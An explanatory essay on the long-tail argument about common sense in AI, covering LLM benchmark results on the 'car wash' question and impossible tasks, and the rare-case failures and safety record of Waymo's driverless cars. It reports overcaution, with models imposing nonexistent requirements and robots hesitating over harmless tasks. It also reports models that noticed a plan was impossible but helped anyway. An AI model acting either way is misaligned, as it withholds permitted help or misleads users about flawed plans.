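The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as likely as driving. Mentioning the car wash lowered its scores by 2.5 on average. A drop of that size takes +0.9 to −1.6, which makes driving about five times as likely as walking. The model was right mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write out a reason, it was right in only one of ten runs, so the form of the question also matters.

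A second experiment used 19 other scenarios in which a hidden requirement rules out the tempting choice, each with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the temptation. Across 14 models, accuracy was 70.0% with the strong version, 76.1% with the medium and 84.3% with the weak. Each scenario's requirement was the same in all three versions, and there is little reason to think that the weaker versions described much more common situations. Misleading resemblance therefore lowers accuracy in a way that rarity does not explain.

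Li and colleagues did not vary how rare the situation was. A further test could keep the 50-metre distance and the need to bring the vehicle, but replace the car with a hearse or a horse-drawn carriage. If models recommended walking more often for these rarer vehicles, that would show that rarity affects their answers too.

#### How frequency makes a question misleading

The two explanations are connected, because the misleading answer comes from the head of the distribution. People often discuss whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby, and walking is usually the better advice. Hardly anyone asks this about a car wash, and reporting bias adds to the problem because nobody needs to write that a car must be there to be washed. As a result, the model has much more text that supports walking than text that directly supports driving.

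A language model can do well on a new situation where the usual rule applies and badly on an equally rare one where it doesn't. Its performance depends on how the evidence for the exception compares with the evidence for the rule. This differs from the simple version of step 3 in the long-tail argument, in which a system such as Hutter's lookup learner fails because it has seen no examples of a category.

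The car wash question also resembles the example of the pin in water, where the correct conclusion differs from the one for the pin in the carrot. A model that generalises broadly from common cases will handle the harpsichord shop example well but may make more mistakes about the car wash.

### Checking that the answer changes when it should

A model that chooses to drive may have inferred why the car has to be there, or it may default to driving as the safer answer. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions, called CORE-100, to distinguish the two. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one a person can easily carry.

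Five people rated every version. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the raters largely agreed, and finalized the questions before asking any model. The table shows how often people and some of the ten models chose the option the requirement calls for, such as driving.

| | When the requirement applied | After the edit removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
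| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

An ideal model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. A model that always chose to drive would score 100% in both, so it would rank first on a test without the edited versions. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions with a requirement, but fourth when the edited questions were also counted.

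DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters. The raters' scores are somewhat inflated because their own ratings decided which questions stayed in the test. Li and colleagues used the versions of the ten models available in July 2026, and did not test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6.

Most models now generally handle hidden requirements well. They still struggle mainly with questions like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination. The models got 73% of those right when the requirement applied, compared with 92–100% for other kinds. When someone wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers about such requirements were correct.

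Li and colleagues also tried adding general instructions, such as to think step by step or to list everything the goal requires. Only one of 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the requirements hardly changed its accuracy when a requirement applied, but made it impose nonexistent requirements about five percentage points more often. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) similarly reports that getting a model to mention a prerequisite made it more accurate when the prerequisite applied, but also led it to apply the prerequisite where it didn't belong. The robot models in the EmbodiSafety tests showed the same trade-off when safety training made them hesitate over harmless tasks.

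### Knowing a fact and using it

More text about rare situations might help a model that lacks a piece of knowledge, but the remedy is less obvious if the model has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) investigates which problem models have, using 1,145 tasks that can't work as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. Each task includes numbers that could prompt a calculation, such as distances, costs or times.

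Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it objected to the impossible plan in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 objected in 45.5%, carried out the calculation without objecting in 32.4%, and noticed the problem but helped anyway in 21.7%. The models failed more often when a task contained more numbers, which is further evidence that irrelevant but prominent details mislead them.

Wu and colleagues then took tasks on which four models had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the misleading task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models had the necessary common sense but the task suppressed it.

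For those cases the conclusion is plausible but not very surprising, because the models' first answers had already identified the problem. The experiment left out cases in which a model raised no objection, and some of those may involve knowledge the model lacks. The car wash answers are better evidence that models often have the knowledge, since the same model could give the right reason on one run and recommend the short walk on the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this and was right in four of ten runs.

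The low scores also need caution, because Wu and colleagues rewrote their tasks until a strong model failed them and kept the ones that exposed a failure. They say that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. It also contains no workable tasks, so a model that objected to every plan would get a perfect score. Telling models to check first whether the task is feasible raised the scores substantially, but without workable tasks, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement rather than more frequent objections.

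### Do new examples show that nothing has changed?

In their later writing, Davis and Marcus argue that developers fix a system's failures on individual examples once those examples become well known, but people keep finding new ones. On this view, success on a famous question reveals little about a system's common sense. Danilevsky similarly told IBM that the car wash question and a riddle involving an upside-down cup had stopped working as tests because models had learned them from discussions on Reddit, a site whose text often ends up in training data.

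The usual reply is that scores have also risen on questions the models could not have seen. In November 2026, for example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with pictures, in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote new questions and kept only those on which at least one of five models from earlier in the year had made a mistake. The five best models still answered 96–98% correctly on a single try.

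The questions come in 136 groups of four similar ones. On average, the same five models got all four right in 85.8% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Most of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right with a probability of 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The errors therefore seem to be scattered more than concentrated in a few types of question that the models can't answer.

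This is strong evidence of progress on easy questions, but little evidence about common sense in particular. Only 16 of the 544 questions are categorized as commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

The car wash question offers some evidence that models learn more than famous examples. Wunderlich published the results four days after Kévin's post, so training on the discussion is unlikely to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly ten times out of ten. The same model later got every CORE-100 question with a hidden requirement right, including those about things that must be at the destination. It chose the more demanding option too often when nothing required it, but still changed its answer in about four out of five question pairs.

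#### Why both sides can be right

People can keep finding new failures even while models improve rapidly. Suppose one model fails on one everyday question in 1,000 and its successor on one in 10,000. Someone who tries 100,000 questions will find about 100 failures in the old model and 10 in the new one, and ten examples are still enough for an article. This is what one would expect from the long-tail argument, because the error rate can keep falling while the list of rare cases that still cause errors remains very long.

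Rising scores on SimpleBench do not necessarily show better commonsense reasoning. Developers know what kinds of question it contains, and a model can get better at trick questions by becoming more suspicious. That suspicion could cause mistakes in ordinary use, where most questions are not tricks. If someone asks whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, the model should say that walking is fine.

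Testing models on both a famous question and new questions with the same hidden requirement would help to settle the dispute. If a new model solved the car wash question but did no better than its predecessor on questions about rental cars, boats and tyres, that would favour Davis and Marcus. Equal improvement on the famous and new questions would favour the reply, provided the model also stopped telling people to take the car when they only wanted a gift card.

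Another approach would be to test models repeatedly on everyday situations that nobody had selected for difficulty. Researchers could collect the practical questions that a few hundred households asked in one week, and repeat this every year with new households. The results would support Davis and Marcus's view if the share of foolish answers stopped falling while scores on published benchmarks kept rising, and would support their critics if the share kept falling. Each test would have to be very large, because a good model makes few mistakes on ordinary questions.

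## Rare cases with high costs

Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash loses a few minutes, but a self-driving car that misjudges an equally rare situation could kill someone. Step 6 of the long-tail argument, that a little commonsense knowledge helps little, is a claim about value, so testing it requires knowing how serious failures are as well as how often they occur.

### When partial success pays

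Davis and Marcus argue that individual commonsense facts are fairly easy to collect but often of little use, because each one rarely comes up. A complete commonsense reasoner would be worth a lot, especially in robotics, but its builders might see the benefit only after finishing much of the work. Davis and Marcus think this helps to explain the slow progress, since software companies prefer projects that pay off at every stage. They concede that partial success may be "extremely valuable" in a given application.

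Each claim can be true of a different kind of task. Suppose an errand requires 20 pieces of everyday knowledge and fails if any of them is missing. A robot with a 50% chance of having each piece completes about one errand in a million. At 90% it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Most of the improvement comes above 90%, which fits the payoff argument. But if each errand needs only one piece of knowledge, a robot that has half of the pieces completes half of the errands.

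How reliable a product must be also depends on the cost of failure. If a success is worth $1 and a failure costs $1, a product is worth using once it succeeds more than half the time. If a failure costs $1,000, the product has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Google Translate was useful in 2015 despite its trouble with the word "working", because readers can often guess what a clumsy sentence means.

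Some products are useful early in their development because a person handles everything they can't. Automatic emergency braking, for example, prevents about half of rear-end crashes, according to the self-driving car company Waymo. Rear-end crashes are about a quarter of all crashes, so a system that can do almost nothing except brake in time could prevent roughly one crash in eight.

Chat assistants are a counterexample to the point about incentives. People were already paying for them in February 2026, when most of the models Wunderlich tested failed the car wash question. Developers could earn money from writing, translation and programming while the assistants' common sense was still patchy, so nobody had to finance a complete commonsense reasoner first. A driverless car is a harder test of the payoff argument because no driver can take over.

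### An average that keeps climbing

A very rare event can matter more than all the common ones together. *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (Nautilus, 2017), an extract from Hector Levesque's book of the same name, illustrates this with the imaginary task of estimating the average of a trillion numbers from a random sample.

The first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. The first five average 12, and all ten average 100. The estimate then stays near 100 until, after about 1,000 draws, a value of one million raises it to about 1,000. After a million draws, a value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000. It then seems steady for a billion draws, until a value of 100 trillion raises it to 100,000.

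| Size of number | How often it appears | What it adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly below 1,000 | Almost always | About 100 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 100 trillion | 1 in a billion | 100,000 |

Rare events dominate an average only if their size grows faster than their frequency falls. Here, each of the large numbers is 1,000 times rarer than the previous one but 10,000 times larger, so it adds ten times as much to the average. If it were only 100 times larger, it would add a tenth as much, and the estimate would soon settle.

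Levesque then treats each number as the deaths a new technology causes in one simulated year. The technology would replace something that kills 36,000 people a year, which is Levesque's figure for US road deaths in 2012. After a billion simulations, the expected toll is 10,000 and the technology looks well worth introducing. One more simulation raises the expected toll to 100,000 and reverses the decision. Such a reversal is plausible in this example, because a billion simulations have a 37% chance of missing a value that occurs once in a billion.

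No technology could kill 100 trillion people, and Levesque calls the example somewhat extreme. Real losses have an upper limit. If that limit is low, as it is for a crash involving one car, the average loss eventually stabilizes.

### Adding costs to the long tail

Levesque's long tail lies in the size of outcomes, and three rare values are enough to produce it. For Davis and Marcus, the tail consists of a vast number of categories, none of which has to be especially costly. A single formula covers both:

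expected loss per instance = sum over k of f_k × e_k × c_k

Here f_k is the frequency of category k, e_k is the share of its instances on which the system fails, and c_k is the average cost of a failure. Hutter's formula for the learning curve is the special case in which every failure costs the same.

The table applies the formula to a million robotaxi trips, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Trips | Failure rate | Failures | Cost of each | Expected loss |
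|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 989,990 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | $1,000 | $9,900 |
| Odd but harmless, such as a sofa in the road | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| A child running out from behind a school bus | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | $10 million | $1,000,000 |

The odd but harmless situations cause 99% of the failures, but the case involving the child accounts for 98% of the expected loss. A developer who only counted failures would therefore work on harmless cases such as the sofa. Most passenger complaints would come from the long tail of categories, but whether the service was acceptable would depend on one rare category with severe consequences.

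### How many miles are enough?

Developers can't put the right values into this formula until they have seen enough failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers.

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that a car exactly as dangerous as they are would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

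(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

For a death rate F of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the distance n that must be driven without a death is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, meeting the same standard would take about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars.

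Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock point out that safety becomes harder to measure as cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

### The curse of rarity

Rare dangers are also hard to learn from. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng criticize the field for using the term "long-tail challenge" loosely, without defining it. They argue that learning is difficult mainly because dangerous events are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about them. They do not consider the shape of the distribution essential. A road with only one rare danger would have no long tail of categories, but a car would still have trouble learning to avoid that danger.

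Their argument concerns how neural networks train. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how it should adjust the network's parameters and averages the results. If one moment of driving in a million is dangerous, only about one batch of 1,000 moments in every thousand contains a dangerous one. The other batches mainly add random variation. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that counts only the dangerous moments and sets the rest to zero. If the adjustments from ordinary moments cancel out on average, and are typically as large as those from dangerous moments, then:

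variance of the usual average ≥ (1/p) × variance when only dangerous moments count

Here p is the share of moments that are dangerous. If p is one in a million, the usual method needs at least a million times as much data to be equally precise. Liu and Feng say the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In terms of p, the lower limit is proportional to 1/p. They also say the two assumptions keep the theory simple and need not hold exactly in practice.

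Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of less than 1,000 to one, but the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they get into fewer dangerous situations from which they could learn. This obstacle differs from the one in Hutter's model, where a single example of each category was enough.

### Waymo's safety record

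Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
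|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's advantage was smallest for rear-end crashes, which caused injuries 48% less often than with human drivers, compared with 96% less often for crashes at intersections.

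The figures are the company's own, but they are based on legally required crash reports that anyone can check. The insurance industry institute IIHS also found a large difference in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, with Waymo's rate of crash involvement 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

The comparison has limits. The human drivers include people who were drunk or tired, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. The cities get little or no snow, and the comparison excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too little on them. Although 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, that calculation assumed a record with no deaths and used the rate for all US roads. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

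### Buses, roadworks and floods

Despite the good average, failures recur in particular situations, such as when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and other vehicles must not pass it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations by Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta. One car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

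Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said its new software had been in all the affected cars since mid-November. But most of the incidents happened after that, and in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Waymo also says it has had no citation over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

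School buses are a small part of traffic, but they are familiar and the rule is simple, so people had already thought of this case. The cars at fault often slowed or stopped before passing the bus. In most traffic, a stopped car should move on once its way looks clear. The software may therefore have applied the usual response where it was wrong, as language models did in the car wash question. This is only a guess, since NHTSA has not yet determined the causes.

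Roadworks have caused similar trouble. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco in November 2026, although Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. Another car appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped freeway rides in every other market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

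A week later, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars couldn't get through and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service there. Dozens of its cars had also got stuck in traffic after the city's fireworks on 4 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, and that one with passengers inside drove over a lit firework, though nobody was injured.

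The flood and the fireworks affected many cars at once. Flooded streets may be extremely rare per mile driven, but heavy enough rain exposes a whole fleet to them on the same morning. Ten cars that break down in different weeks only inconvenience their passengers, but if they break down around one hospital in the same hour, they could block an ambulance. The harm from a failure depends on what the other cars are doing, which the simple formula leaves out.

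### How developers deal with rare cases

Developers can reduce any of the three terms in the formula: how often a car encounters a difficult situation, how often it fails there, or how much harm a failure causes.

A company reduces the first by choosing where and when its cars drive. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and taken some cars off the road before pausing the service. The freeway ban similarly reduces the cars' exposure to construction zones. Limiting service this way means the cars meet fewer rare cases, but it doesn't teach them to handle those cases, and it leaves passengers without a ride.

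Simulation can lower the failure rate. University of Michigan Engineering (2023) describes virtual vehicles that learn from records of real traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test. These situations come up far more often than in real traffic, so testing can go thousands of times faster. In later work, researchers trained driving software on simulated near misses as well as failures. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at the university's test facility.

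Simulation can produce unusual combinations of familiar manoeuvres, such as a driver cutting in just as another brakes. But like staged encounters on the road, it covers only what someone has thought to include. Liu and Feng also recommend models that generalise and reason better. They note that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and suggest that vision-language models could supply some of the general knowledge missing from driving data.

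Remote help uses human common sense for the cases that software can't handle. Waymo says its cars can contact a person for more information in difficult or uncommon situations, and that this has helped it expand safely. Such help can be cheap because these situations are rare. At the time of an earlier safety update, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If they needed help once every 1,000 miles and each request took two minutes, about four full-time workers could answer every request.

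But a car sends a request for help only if it detects something unusual. The cars that drove past school buses apparently treated the situation as one they could handle. And staff who can easily answer scattered requests may be overwhelmed when dozens of cars get stuck at once.

When neither the software nor a person can find a way forward, the car can stop. Stopping usually does far less harm than a crash, so a car can be safe without understanding every situation it meets. But stopping can still cause harm and delay. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but not the time that other people lose in a traffic jam. Developers have to make a car stop often enough to be safe but not so often that it is useless, a trade-off that the EmbodiSafety tests also found in robots.

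### Deploying before the tail is finished

RAND researchers have argued against waiting to introduce self-driving cars until they are nearly perfect. In a RAND model that Waymo cites, introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in wide use would travel more miles and improve faster.

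Levesque's example suggests the objection that the average harm so far might leave out a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Waymo's record gives a rough estimate of how bad such a disaster would have to be to outweigh the cars' safety benefit. If a kind of event has not occurred in 271 million miles, its true frequency is probably below one in 90 million miles, by the same rule that gave RAND's 275 million. Over those 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or one fewer every 5 million miles. Even if the unseen event happened once every 90 million miles, it would have to do as much harm as about 18 such crashes to cancel that benefit.

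One car could hardly do that much harm in an ordinary crash, but a faulty update or a cyberattack could if it affected thousands of cars at once. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of crashes. The estimate also assumes that future miles resemble past ones, so it does not cover snow or freeways. Levesque's warning therefore applies mainly to failures that many cars share and to places where they have not yet driven.

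The long tail probably delayed the deployment of driverless cars, but it hasn't prevented it, since Waymo carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas. Liu and Feng recall that by 2015 several companies had announced that they would mass-produce self-driving cars before 2020, and they name the difficulty of rare dangerous events as one of the main reasons this didn't happen. The payoff argument is therefore partly right about driverless cars, which needed years of investment before they could carry paying passengers. But they began carrying them well before they could handle everything on the road.

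Whether other machines can do the same depends largely on whether they can stop with little harm or disruption when something unusual happens. A robot waiter can put down the glass and call a colleague, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.
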